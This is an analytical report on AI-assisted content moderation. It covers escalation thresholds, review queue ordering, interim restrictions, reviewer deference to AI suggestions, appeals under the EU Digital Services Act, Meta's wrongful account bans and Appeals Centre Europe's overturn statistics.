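The cut-offs assume that the platform knows the probability that a complaint is valid. In practice it has several rough measures of uncertainty, which would send different cases to reviewers. A platform might want people to judge satire, reclaimed slurs and coded insults, which people often disagree about, or to judge the cases where the software's mistakes would do the most harm.

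Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, found that no single signal served both aims. The test used 142,658 public comments, each labelled with the share of human raters who called it toxic. The model returned probabilities instead of text for one main question, whether the comment was toxic, and nine narrower ones. This cost about $0.000025 per comment. Yadav compared two signals: how close the main probability was to 0.50, and how uncertain the model was on six of the narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult.

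The narrower questions were much better than the main answer at finding the comments that divided the raters. They scored 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the main answer scored 0.46. The model could give a near-certain answer even when raters disagreed. It gave one sarcastic comment a 96% chance of being toxic, though only 30% of raters had called it toxic.

The ranking reversed when Yadav measured cost, counting a missed toxic comment as 5, a wrongful removal as 1 and a review as 0.5. Escalating by the main answer gave an average cost of 0.504, compared with 0.417 for perfect knowledge. Escalating by the narrower questions gave 0.542, almost the same as choosing comments at random (0.546). The cut-offs explain why. If raters split evenly, removing the comment has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as a review, so reviewing it does not lower the expected cost.

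The main answer won partly by luck. The model was so overconfident that when it scored a comment at 0.50, only 24% of raters called the comment toxic, which happens to be near the cost-based threshold of 17%. After Yadav corrected the scores, escalating the comments closest to 0.50 did worse than random choice. Ranking comments by the expected cost of the software's best decision did as well as the original signal, without relying on that coincidence. The main answer also beat the narrower questions in 12 of 15 combinations of costs, losing only when a miss was just twice as bad as a wrongful removal.

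These results come from one model, and from comments rather than complaints. The sample was chosen to include many contested comments. On 7,599 posts from another dataset, about hate speech, using the narrower questions to find disagreement worked barely better than chance. The calculation also treats a 50–50 split among raters as a 50% chance that removal is wrong, but some disputes have no right answer for a reviewer to find.

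One could argue that people should decide contested cases even if this saves nothing. The cost estimates can reflect that view. If the cost of wrongly removing satire is set at 3 instead of 1, the upper cut-off rises from 0.50 to 0.83 and reviewers see the evenly contested posts. A platform that wants human judgement on satire should therefore state the cost of wrongly removing it, rather than rely on the software's uncertainty to send those posts to reviewers.

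A more complex measure of uncertainty doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions about which cases to review. Yu and colleagues combined six signs of uncertainty into a signal that identified the river model's errors slightly better than the model's confidence did. But decisions based on confidence cost less, 0.416 a day compared with 0.567, partly because the combined signal sent more days to an expert.

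A statistical guarantee can also hold overall while the errors that matter most go undetected. Conformal prediction lists every answer the software can't rule out and guarantees that the list contains the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. A platform could escalate any complaint whose list includes both "valid" and "invalid". In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026), the standard guarantee held overall, but in the worst datasets the lists contained the right answer for fewer than 1% of rare cases. Setting the guarantee separately for rare and common cases raised coverage of rare cases by an average of 62 percentage points. The 15 datasets were about subjects such as fraud and disease, not moderation, but a queue with few valid complaints could have the same problem.

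### When there are too few reviewers

Assigning a fixed penalty to each review assumes that a reviewer is available. According to figures cited by Lykouris and Weng, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers and 60 billion posts a month in mid-2023, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. Most escalated complaints have to wait, and delaying a valid complaint does some of the same harm as wrongly denying it.

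If 30% of the harm from a false denial happens before a reviewer opens the complaint, escalation has an expected cost of 0.5 + 3p, even with perfect reviewers. The range of p in which complaints are worth reviewing then shrinks from 0.05–0.50 to about 0.07–0.13. If 45% of the harm happens during the wait, no complaint is worth escalating, and the software should grant or deny each one immediately.

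Evidence from social media platforms suggests that delay is a practical concern. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a year of records from the European Union's public database of moderation decisions to measure how long illegal content had stayed up on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. Delays ranged from days to weeks and sometimes reached a year. In a simulation of how such content spreads among about 10,000 accounts, removal within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw it, but removal after a couple of weeks, a typical delay on most of the platforms, made almost no difference.

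The delays start at posting, so they include time before anyone complained. The study also covered only content that platforms had labelled illegal, but platforms attribute more than 99% of their decisions to their own rules. Its outcome is exposure, which isn't the same as harm, because even a late removal can help the victim when an intimate image is posted.

Lykouris and Weng argue that fixed cut-offs are a poor fit for a queue whose length keeps changing. Their rule escalates a post only if the expected harm of relying on the software is greater than the delay the post would impose on others, which the rule estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. A long queue therefore has the same effect as assigning a greater loss to each review. If congestion raised that loss from 0.5 to 0.8, the platform would review only complaints scored between 0.08 and 0.20. It could return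 to the wider range when the queue shortened.

They also object that an average can hide the cases most in need of review. Suppose half the posts in one group do 1 point of harm and the other half do 1 point of good. The group looks borderline, but a wrong decision loses only 1 point, and a review saves half a point on average. In another group, one post in ten does 40 points of harm and the rest do 10 points of good each. The average is clearly good, so the software leaves all of them up, but reviewing one saves 4 points on average. Reviewers should see the second group first, even though the software is more confident about it.

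In Lykouris and Weng's model, if posts stay in circulation 100 times as long, the avoidable harm per period can grow 100-fold when using only software or only people, but only about tenfold under their rule. The proof assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they do, the rule would need the correction for errors described above to avoid escalating too much.

Staffing also affects which prediction model is best. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) proposes choosing the model, the number of reviewers and the amount of automatic filtering together, based on their total cost. A model with higher measured accuracy can be the worse choice if its mistakes add many more cases to the queue.

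### Putting the queue in order

The platform has to decide which waiting complaints to review first. Suppose one complaint is about a long video that may contain a threat. It has a 50% chance of being valid and takes 30 minutes to review. If it is valid, the video does 6 points of harm an hour. Another complaint, about an intimate photo, has a 30% chance of being valid and takes two minutes to review. If it is valid, the photo does 4 points of harm an hour.

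The video has the higher expected harm, at 3 points an hour against 1.2. But opening it first makes the photo wait 30 minutes, which costs 0.6 points. Opening the photo first makes the video wait two minutes, which costs 0.1. The photo should go first. The general rule is to rank complaints by:

(Probability of being valid × harm per hour of delay) ÷ minutes needed for review

Complaints can be ranked by the expected harm that each minute of a reviewer's time prevents. Researchers who study queues have long known that this ranking is best if each case does harm at a steady rate while it waits. Ranking by severity alone would be a poor substitute, because a few more hours of waiting change little if a grave harm is already complete, while a lesser harm that is spreading quickly may need review at once.

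Platforms have used simpler rules. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) reports that LinkedIn has ranked posts by their probability of breaking a rule, and that Meta has multiplied this probability by each post's recent views. Meta's researchers have also considered using predicted future views. Two of the study's four authors work at Meta.

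Each of these rules can waste reviewers' time when nobody knows which posts will become popular. In the study's example, a text post and a video arrive every hour, and one reviewer can check one item an hour. An unchecked text does 2 points of harm an hour for five hours. An unchecked video does 3 points in its first hour. After that, half of the videos do no more harm, and the rest do 6 points an hour for four hours. Ranking by either current or expected future harm puts each new video first, so the reviewer never reaches the texts, which together do 10 points of harm an hour.

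It is better to leave each new video for an hour, then check only those that start spreading quickly. The reviewer spends no time on videos that have stopped spreading and uses the remaining time for new texts. The loss is 3 points an hour from the videos and an average of 5 from the texts that nobody checks, or 8 in total.

Gocmen and colleagues turn this idea into a practical score by capping the number of future views that can count towards a post's priority. They tested it on the viewing histories of 14,041 YouTube videos, with reviewers able to check 1% to 20% of items. The score reduced views of violating content by at least 3.6% compared with the existing methods. It matched the two methods that use view counts with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. The researchers assigned each video's probability of breaking a rule at random, so the gains on a real platform may differ.

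The method also treats every violating view as equally harmful, which doesn't suit intimate images. A platform could keep the method and replace views with estimated harm, but it shouldn't wait to find out whether an intimate image will spread.

### Hiding a post while it waits

An interim restriction changes who bears the cost of the delay. If the platform hides a post until someone reviews it, the victim of a valid complaint is protected during the wait, and the poster in an invalid one loses the use of the post. Hiding is better than leaving the post up when:

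p × harm to the victim during the wait > (1 − p) × harm to the poster during the wait

In the earlier example, 30% of the harm from a false denial, or 3 units, happened during the wait. Suppose hiding a permitted post for the same period does its owner 0.05 units of harm. The platform should then hide any waiting post with a score above about 0.02. Escalation becomes worthwhile again for scores between about 0.05 and 0.47, nearly the whole range that would apply without delays. Hiding posts while they wait can therefore make human review useful when the queue would otherwise be too slow.

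The calculation changes if the post is urgent. A day's wait might destroy 80% of the value of a call to a protest that evening. The poster then loses 0.8 units, and hiding the post is justified only if its score is above about 0.21. Below that, a quick review is better.

In Lykouris and Weng's model, the software decides as soon as a post arrives whether it stays up, and decides separately whether to ask a person to review it. A reviewer can later reverse the first decision. Because the two decisions are separate, uncertainty about a post doesn't automatically leave it visible.

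Publishers already use software to decide whether a comment appears before a moderator reviews it. In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) studied comments on AOL, where software from the moderation company OpenWeb either publishes a comment and sends it to a moderator, or holds it until a moderator approves it. Barnoy compared these choices with the moderators' final decisions on ten abusive or otherwise uncivil comments. The software had published three of the five that moderators later blocked, and held one of the five that they approved. Ten comments are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they show that an interim decision can expose readers to comments that are later blocked, or delay comments that are later approved.

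Interim restrictions can benefit dishonest reporters even when their complaints are rejected. A false complaint the day before an election can hide a post until the vote is over, and restoring the post afterward can't make up for the views it lost. The platform can limit this by refusing to hide the same post again over the same allegation once a reviewer has cleared it.

Hiding a post also removes the platform's main reason to review it quickly, because the reporter is satisfied, the victim is safe for now, and only the poster is still waiting. If the queue ranks complaints only by harm to victims, hidden posts will stay at the bottom, and posts that were wrongly hidden will stay hidden, which makes each one a permanent false approval of the complaint. The platform should instead rank hidden posts by how much delay harms the poster. Hidden posts also get no new views, so the platform can't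 learn by waiting whether they would have spread.

A fixed time limit would prevent permanent restrictions, but if hidden posts reappear automatically after 48 hours, an overloaded platform will republish intimate images that nobody has checked. For grave harms, it is safer to move the complaint up the queue as the limit approaches. Restoring the post automatically does less damage when the complaint is about an alleged insult.

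### Whose judgement counts as correct

Barnoy's study shows how much an error rate can depend on who decides the right answers. OpenWeb asked 863 registered users about the same ten comments, which included threats, hate speech and exposure of private information. The users chose to leave comments up in 66% of their decisions. The software had published seven of the ten, and the professional moderators approved five.

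Users agreed with the software in 65% of their decisions and with the moderators in 54%. Counted individually, 523 users agreed more often with the software and only 118 agreed more often with the moderators. In 35% of the decisions to leave a comment up, users accepted that it was toxic but didn't think it was bad enough to remove.

This doesn't mean the software is more accurate than the moderators, because it made a different decision. Its "publish" meant only that a comment could appear while it awaited a check. The users also saw each comment without the surrounding conversation, and OpenWeb ran the survey itself. The study used two comments for each type of abuse, which is too few to show which types cause the most disagreement.

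Popular opinion can also be a poor guide to how much harm an error does. Users voted 78% of the time to keep up a comment that moderators had blocked for exposing private information. Readers aren't affected when a stranger's private details stay online, but the stranger may be seriously harmed. A platform could reasonably ask users how much rudeness to allow but leave decisions about private information to trained staff.

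Reviewing may also change reviewers' judgement. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) studied 199 moderators at a global moderation company, mostly in India and the Philippines. Seeing false claims at work made the moderators more likely to believe them later, and prompting them to think about accuracy protected them against this effect. The experiment concerned misinformation, not abuse, but it is a reason to keep measuring reviewers' error rates after training.

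### How the parties' style sways reviewers

Reviewers can favour whichever side sounds more official. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) asked 50 people to judge disputes between customers and businesses on the Chinese review site Dianping. The researchers altered some statements by adding a reference to platform rules, a threat of consequences, an offer of compensation, technical language or irrelevant detail. Half the participants also saw a suggested verdict with reasons.

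Among the participants who saw no suggestion, all five additions shifted support towards the business. Mentions of compensation raised the share who chose "support the merchant" by 15.5 percentage points, and threats raised it by 11.2 points. The effect of similar words could depend on whether the business or the customer used them. One participant saw a business's offer of compensation as a sign of sincerity, while another called a customer's request for a discount an unreasonable demand.

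The participants weren't professional moderators, and the study measured changes in their verdicts, not whether the verdicts were right. But complaints about online harm often involve a similar imbalance. A company can send a copyright notice full of legal references, while a teenager may write two angry sentences about a humiliating photo. A platform can reduce this imbalance by giving reviewers the facts from both sides in the same short format.

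### Whether the AI's verdict sways them

Li and colleagues labelled the suggestions in their experiment "AI" but based them on the judgements of human moderators. They could therefore measure the effect of the label and the advice without depending on the quality of a particular model. The advice weakened the effect of threats, compensation, technical language and irrelevant detail. Participants said it drew their attention back to the points in dispute.

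The AI's advice also made official-sounding claims more persuasive. When a statement cited platform rules, support for the business was 8.3 points higher among people who saw the advice than among those who didn't. Links became persuasive too, although they led nowhere. One participant trusted citations more because of "the verification by AI", but nothing had verified them. Since the advice was deliberately good, the experiment can't show how often people would follow bad advice.

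*Bias in the Loop* (2025) addresses that risk more directly in its discussion of anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first answer one sees. People with a favourable view of AI relied too much on its suggestions, while sceptics caught more of its errors. Paying people had no consistent effect, so a platform can't assume that accuracy bonuses will solve the problem.

Even slight deference to the software's answer can cancel the benefit of the cost-based threshold. Suppose reviewers receive the 2,000 complaints that scored 0.15 in the earlier queue, of which 300 are valid. The software displays the more likely answer, "no violation", on all of them. Reviewers who judge independently err 10% of the time. Reviewers swayed by the display accept its answer in 30% of cases and judge the rest independently, with the same 10% error rate.

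| | False denials | False approvals | Accuracy | Cost of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 30 | 170 | 90% | 470 |
| Swayed reviewers | 111 | 119 | 88.5% | 1,229 |

Accuracy hardly changes, so a manager who watched only that figure might not notice that false denials almost quadruple. The total cost, including reviews, is 2,229, compared with 1,700 for granting every complaint unread. Displaying the more likely answer brings back the threshold of 0.50, which the platform had rejected because it left too many victims exposed.

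Changing the form of the advice can help. In Li and colleagues' study, suggestions that explained only what was wrong with the opposing side's case moved participants towards the customer, while suggestions with purely supportive or mixed reasons had no significant effect. This possible remedy also calls for caution, because a platform's wording can decide close cases.

A safer design is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's answer, and then let them change it. The platform would learn how often seeing the answer leads reviewers to fix a mistake and how often it leads them to make one. It can also add test cases with known answers and a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. The cut-off formula should use the share of valid test complaints that reviewers then deny, since this measures how they perform when they use the AI.

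## Hearing appeals from reporters and posters

Some errors remain even with good thresholds and careful reviewers, and an appeal may be the last chance to correct them. Reporters appeal to make the platform act on a complaint it denied, and posters appeal to undo a removal or a ban. Both kinds of appeal need a different decision-maker, who must consider facts that the first decision lacked and answer soon enough to help.

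### Why rerunning the same model corrects so little

Suppose a platform's software bans 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly, and every owner appeals. If the platform runs the same software on the same posts, it will get the same answers, so all 100 wrongful bans will stand. An independent reviewer who errs in 10% of cases would uphold only ten of those bans.

Many appeal systems fall somewhere in between. A simple model assumes that the second decision-maker repeats the first decision in a share of cases, r, and judges the rest independently with an error rate of e:

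Chance that a wrongful ban survives an appeal = r + (1 − r) × e

The table uses an error rate of 10%. The values of r are invented, except for the 30% in the second row, which comes from the earlier example of reviewers who saw the software's answer.

| Who decides the appeal | r | Wrongful bans upheld (of 100) | Rightful bans reversed (of 900) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer | 0 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
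| Reviewer swayed by the first decision | 0.3 | 37 | 63 | 90% |
| Different model with similar weaknesses | 0.5 | 55 | 45 | 90% |
| Same model, same posts | 1 | 100 | 0 | 90% |

All four are equally accurate, so a platform has to test its appeals by how many known mistakes they reverse, rather than by their accuracy.

Using a second company's model to review appeals may not help much. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The tests didn't involve moderation, but a platform should measure how often its two models fail on the same cases before it treats the second model's decision as a review.

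The independent reviewer also lets 90 harmful accounts back. If each of those does twice as much harm as a wrongful ban, the earlier illustrative ratio for threats, the total harm is 10 + 180 = 190 units, compared with 100 if every ban stayed in place. This result depends on everyone appealing. If only 100 of the 900 people whom the platform rightly banned appeal, the reviewer lets back ten of them and the total falls to 30. Appeals are therefore most useful when most of the people who file them were wrongly banned.

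### Facts that the first decision lacked

An independent reviewer can still repeat an error if the case file is misleading. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. If the hackers posted such material, even a perfect reviewer who saw only the posts would uphold the ban, mistaking Rodney for the person who posted them.

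Login records could reveal that mistake. Suppose that hackers had taken over one in ten of the accounts banned for this reason, and that a sudden change of device and password is 20 times as common among those accounts as among the others. Finding such a change would raise the probability of a hijacking from 10% to about 69% (from odds of 1:9 to 20:9). A platform already has these records and could check them before asking the owner for anything.

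Other facts have to come from the person appealing. The European Commission objected in 2025 that Facebook and Instagram users couldn't attach documents to an appeal, for example to prove that a page was theirs. Under commitments Meta made in November 2026, users in the EU will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). In Ströbele Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026), Martha Dimitratou of the campaign group Repro Uncensored asks who will examine those files and how much of that work Meta will automate. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of its case didn't mean it had found that Meta complied with all the rules on reporting.

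Evidence submitted in an appeal can be false, and a hijacker can ask for an account as convincingly as its owner. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. The proof a platform demands should depend on what the appeal would change. Restoring a post to an account gives a liar very little, so a short explanation may be enough. Changing the email address that controls the account can create a new victim, so it warrants much stronger proof.

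### An answer that comes in time

On 17 October 2026, Instagram disabled the account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, on the day of a nationwide protest. The account stayed down for hours, and its administrators waited even longer to regain access. Meta apologised. *Unrühmliche Unternehmensgeschichte* (Ballweber, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesman, the company's AI had flagged unusual activity as a possible bot. *Instagram nahm das No-Kings-Konto vom Netz* (Dobler, 2026) reports that Meta traced the ban to a tool based on the AI model Claude, apparently one connected to the account. The organisers rejected Meta's explanation and accused the company of censorship. Whatever the cause, Meta corrected the error within a day or so, which was too late for the protest.

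For other harms the loss builds up more steadily. By the earlier figures, a 65-day appeal causes 1,620 points of harm to a victim whose intimate image stays up, and 65 points to the owner of a wrongly removed photo. A platform can rank appeals the way it ranks complaints, by the expected harm that each minute of review prevents. That would usually put intimate images first, but it would also move a protest organiser's appeal up the queue on the morning of the march.

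### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 16 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), allows anyone to notify a platform of illegal content. The platform must decide on the notice in a timely and objective way and tell the reporter the result. It may automate this decision if it discloses that it has done so. Article 17 requires the platform to give a poster a clear and specific statement of reasons for a removal or a ban.

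Article 20 gives reporters and posters at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision "without undue delay" if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means." Software may therefore reject a notice by itself, but it may not reject the reporter's complaint about that rejection without staff supervision.

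Lawyers can read this bar in two ways. Verfassungsblog (2024) argued that the wording seems to let people supervise the system at a high level without examining every complaint. The Act's preamble partly supports a stricter reading, because it calls for human review where platforms use automated means, but it doesn't plainly say that a person must read each case. The looser reading would do little for someone wrongly banned, because r stays close to 1 when a supervisor watches monthly statistics while the original model decides the appeals.

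Users can also take a dispute to a settlement body under Article 21. Regulators certify these bodies, which must be impartial and financially independent of platforms and users, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*, a page from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. A body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in complex cases, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, from the Czech regulator, CTU. The platform must engage in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision, and the user can still go to court.

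To limit abuse, Article 23 requires platforms to stop processing notices and complaints from people who often file plainly unfounded ones. Platforms must give a warning first, and the suspension must last for a reasonable period. The complaint and settlement rules don't apply to small companies.

### Wrongful bans, and what Meta says about them

In July 2025 the BBC reported on three Instagram users whom Meta had permanently banned for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored their accounts shortly after journalists raised the cases. It had admitted that summer that it had wrongly suspended some Facebook groups, but denied a wider problem.

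More cases followed in 2026. Camille Hanson and her husband, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, learned in March that Meta had flagged their accounts for fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta replied, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the FTC and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got her accounts back only after The New York Times intervened. Constantin reports that more than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

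In Berlin, the journalist Fran Soza Martínez lost the Instagram accounts of a podcast and an equipment-lending project because Meta had banned the Facebook account linked to them. When he followed the link to appeal, he saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he hadn't sent any. PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform based in Hamburg, paid for a subscription that promises human support. Its founder reached a person once, but that person couldn't help. Ströbele Romero (2026) describes both cases in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*.

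Journalists tend to hear from people with large audiences or good contacts, so these stories can't show how common wrongful bans are. But Meta could recognise some of the mistakes soon after a reporter called. It must have been able to get the facts it needed to correct them, yet the ordinary appeal process hadn't put those facts before anyone who would act on them. Complaints to regulators suggest that inadequate explanations, at least, are a wider problem. Germany's coordinator for the Digital Services Act received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most often about account or service restrictions without adequate reasons, according to InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026).

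Meta defends its new AI tools by saying they make 13% fewer mistakes and detect 10% more violations than its staff, Constantin reports. It also said that older tools had banned all five of the accounts The New York Times asked about. Both points concern the first decision, not the appeal. If staff wrongly ban 1,000 accounts, every owner appeals, and independent reviewers err 10% of the time, 100 people stay banned. Software that makes 13% fewer mistakes wrongly bans 870. If the same software hears their appeals and repeats its decisions, all 870 stay banned, almost nine times as many, even though the software made fewer mistakes at first.

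It's unclear how closely Meta resembles that example, despite its promise in March to keep people involved in appeals against disabled accounts. Ströbele Romero asked whether human oversight of appeals was guaranteed, and how an appeal could work if the system that imposed the ban also judged it. Meta didn't answer, but said it gives reasons for bans as the Digital Services Act requires. The people she interviewed dispute this.

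### A justified ban that came late

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (4 June 2026) was its first decision on a permanent ban. Meta had asked the Board to examine an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it, and a third called her a "whore." The Board upheld the ban because the threats were credible and severe.

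The Board was much more critical of how long Meta had taken. The company reviewed neither threat promptly, and looked at the posts about the journalist together only after she complained to Meta employees she knew. They escalated the case twice. After the first escalation, Meta removed the insult but didn't act on the threats. After the second, it found the threats and banned the account. The Board wrote that someone without the journalist's contacts would have had no recourse. The case also shows that human review can miss threats, since the first escalation went to an internal team and the threats stayed up.

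The Board thought the delay was also unfair to the account holder, because earlier action might have given him more chances to change his behaviour. Meta had restricted the account ten times, but each restriction only stopped it from livestreaming. Instagram has no temporary suspension between that and a permanent ban. The Board suggested a read-only period, in which a user can browse but not post. A mistaken read-only period would do less harm than a mistaken ban, so a platform could justify imposing one earlier and on weaker evidence.

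The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, largely from people who said Meta had banned them wrongly or without a reason they could understand. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. Others described appeals that failed within moments or that they couldn't file at all. Nobody checked these claims, and some of the commenters may have deserved their bans. But an appeal that failed within moments probably never reached a person, even if the ban was right.

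The Board wrote in its guidance to the industry that an appeal isn't effective if a company reruns the same automated process, "expecting different results with the same inputs." It wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing, perhaps with labels such as "it's satire," and human reviewers to handle borderline cases. It also wants banned users to keep access to the reasons for the ban and the appeal form, which they can lose along with the account. Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations, and Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* says it is unclear whether Meta will change much. Users still can't bring their own account bans to the Board.

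### Appeals Centre Europe's decisions

Appeals Centre Europe, a settlement body certified by the Irish regulator, publishes results for both kinds of error. It assesses whether a platform followed its own rules, not whether the content was legal. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, during which the Centre made more than 10,200 decisions, most of them without anyone there seeing the content. If a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour.

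| What the user disputed | Decisions after review | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform left content up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| The platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

The last figure is the total number of default decisions, 7,378, minus the other two groups. A default decision is a finding about the platform's cooperation and does not determine whether the platform was right about the content. Counting defaults as reversals would raise the overall overturn rate from 59% to 88%.

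The Centre disagreed with platforms more often about some types of content than others, which a single overall rate would hide. Where platforms had left up posts that users reported, it disagreed in 70% of 1,433 reviewed cases about hate speech but only 31% of 310 about misinformation. Where platforms had removed posts, it overturned 65% of 100 decisions about restricted goods and 48% of 229 about adult nudity.

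The next report covers October 2025 to September 2026. It overlaps with the earlier one by six months, so the totals can't be added. The overturn rate after review rose to 74%, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The Centre reviewed nearly 5,000 decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud and* (2026) reports that platforms had left up suspected scams in more than 1,000 cases, and that the Centre found 86% broke the platforms' rules.

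Scams explain only a small part of the rise. If they made up 1,000 of 5,000 reviewed cases, the overturn rate for the other 4,000 was still about 71%. Platforms may have got worse, or users and campaign groups may have learned which disputes they can win.

### Why these rates are not error rates

The Centre's overturn rates have the same bias as the figures for platforms' internal appeals, because people mostly dispute decisions they think are wrong. The size of the bias depends on who files:

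Odds that a disputed decision is wrong = odds that any decision is wrong × how much likelier people are to dispute a wrong decision than a right one

An overturn rate of 59% means odds of about 1.4 to 1. If people are 70 times as likely to dispute a wrong decision as a correct one, the platform's error rate is about 2%. If they are 13 times as likely, it is 10%. Nobody has measured that multiplier, so the Centre's figures are consistent with either error rate. Appeal outcomes carry the same bias if a platform uses them as training labels. Estimating the true error rate would require auditing a random sample of all decisions.

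Campaign groups add to the problem because they choose cases to make a point. Three organisations that oppose hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the cases the Centre reviewed about content left up, roughly half the total. The Centre sided with them 68% of the time. Without their cases, the overturn rate would be a little under 60% instead of 63%, a modest difference. Another group filed hundreds of disputes over racist comments after one football match. The Centre had reviewed 20 of these and ruled against Instagram in all of them, but they may reflect a single failure by the platform.

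Missing content also creates a bias. The 35% rate for suspended accounts comes from the few cases where platforms sent the material, and they may have been more willing to send it when they expected to win. The rate for the other 5,000 could be much higher, or lower if platforms mostly lost track of the files.

Still, each reversal in the reviewed cases is an independent finding that a platform misapplied its own rules, usually after it had a chance to correct itself. About 1,000 such findings on hate speech in a year show that the problem is real, though they can't show what share of all hate speech reports it affects.

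### Which side can appeal more easily

Reporters have a large advantage over posters at the settlement stage, although the Digital Services Act formally treats them alike. The post they reported is usually still public, so the Centre can open the link and judge it even if the platform doesn't cooperate. Only the platform holds a removed post or the history of a banned account. This is probably why about a third of decisions on content left up were defaults, compared with two-thirds on removed content and nearly all on accounts. Google sent only two of the more than 850 items the Centre requested in the year to September.

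Even after they win, reporters have trouble getting platforms to act. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the three organisations' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Posters have had some successes. Facebook restored a Czech photographer's picture about three months after the photographer filed a dispute, and TikTok told the Centre it had carried out a decision for a Romanian user whose account it had suspended. But default decisions rarely satisfy banned users, and the Centre hears from frustrated ones every week.

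People accused of the most serious offences may have been the least able to appeal to the Centre. In the year to March, it didn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, which would have excluded someone in Rodney's position. Irish Legal News lists child exploitation and abuse among the main subjects of eligible disputes from Ireland, so the Centre may have since begun to accept some of these cases.

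Slow appeals hurt both reporters and posters. The Centre took 65 days on average in the year to March and has since cut that by about two weeks. Seven weeks is still too long for most victims of intimate-image abuse and for a small business that sells through Instagram. Dimitratou wants the Commission to press Meta for fixed deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. A deadline would help reporters too, since the Act requires timely handling of internal complaints but doesn't set a number of days.

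### Whether the fees reward volume

Users pay little or nothing for a settlement decision. If they win, the platform pays all the fees, according to the European Commission. If they lose, they normally don't have to pay the platform's costs. The law firm Freshfields says settlement bodies therefore typically charge only the platforms, whatever the outcome.

Critics argue that a body paid by the case has a reason to encourage weak disputes and bulk filing. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, and it urges readers of its report to spread the word. Users can also choose among bodies, so one that often sides with them could attract more business, even though it earns nothing extra from any single verdict.

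The rules offer some protection, since fees may not exceed the cost of the procedure and a body can lose its certification if it stops being impartial. The Centre doesn't appear to simply side with its customers either. It upheld 65% of the account suspensions it reviewed and 69% of the decisions to leave up alleged misinformation. But a cap based on costs still lets an organisation grow with its caseload. Default decisions deserve particular attention because they add to the count without requiring anyone to judge the content.

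Charging platforms per case gives them a reason to decide internal appeals correctly and to explain their decisions well enough that fewer people dispute them. Previously, a platform that rejected a valid appeal usually paid nothing for the mistake. The fee is a crude incentive, because the platform pays even when its decision was right, as it was in 41% of the reviewed cases in the year to March.

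Regulators could keep that incentive and weaken the one to chase volume by paying for part of each body's work from a fixed budget, or by lowering the fee for near-identical disputes filed together. They could also send a random sample of decided cases to a second body that doesn't know the first result. If one body overturned far more decisions than the others on the same cases, that would be better evidence of bias than its caseload or its overall overturn rate.

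## Training a model when one error is worse than the other

Reviews and appeals give a platform a growing set of decided complaints, which its engineers can use to train the next model. They can account for unequal error costs in two ways. They can train the model to estimate accurately how likely a complaint is to be valid, then account for the costs when setting the threshold. Or they can build the costs into training, so that the scores already favour the less harmful error. In theory both methods lead to the same decisions, but a platform that uses both counts the costs twice and will grant far too many complaints.

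### Weighting the loss, and counting a cost twice

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are. A standard choice for yes-or-no questions is log-loss. For a complaint with score s, the loss is −ln(s) if the complaint is valid and −ln(1 − s) if it isn't. A score of 0.9 on a valid complaint adds 0.1 to the loss, while a score of 0.1 adds 2.3.

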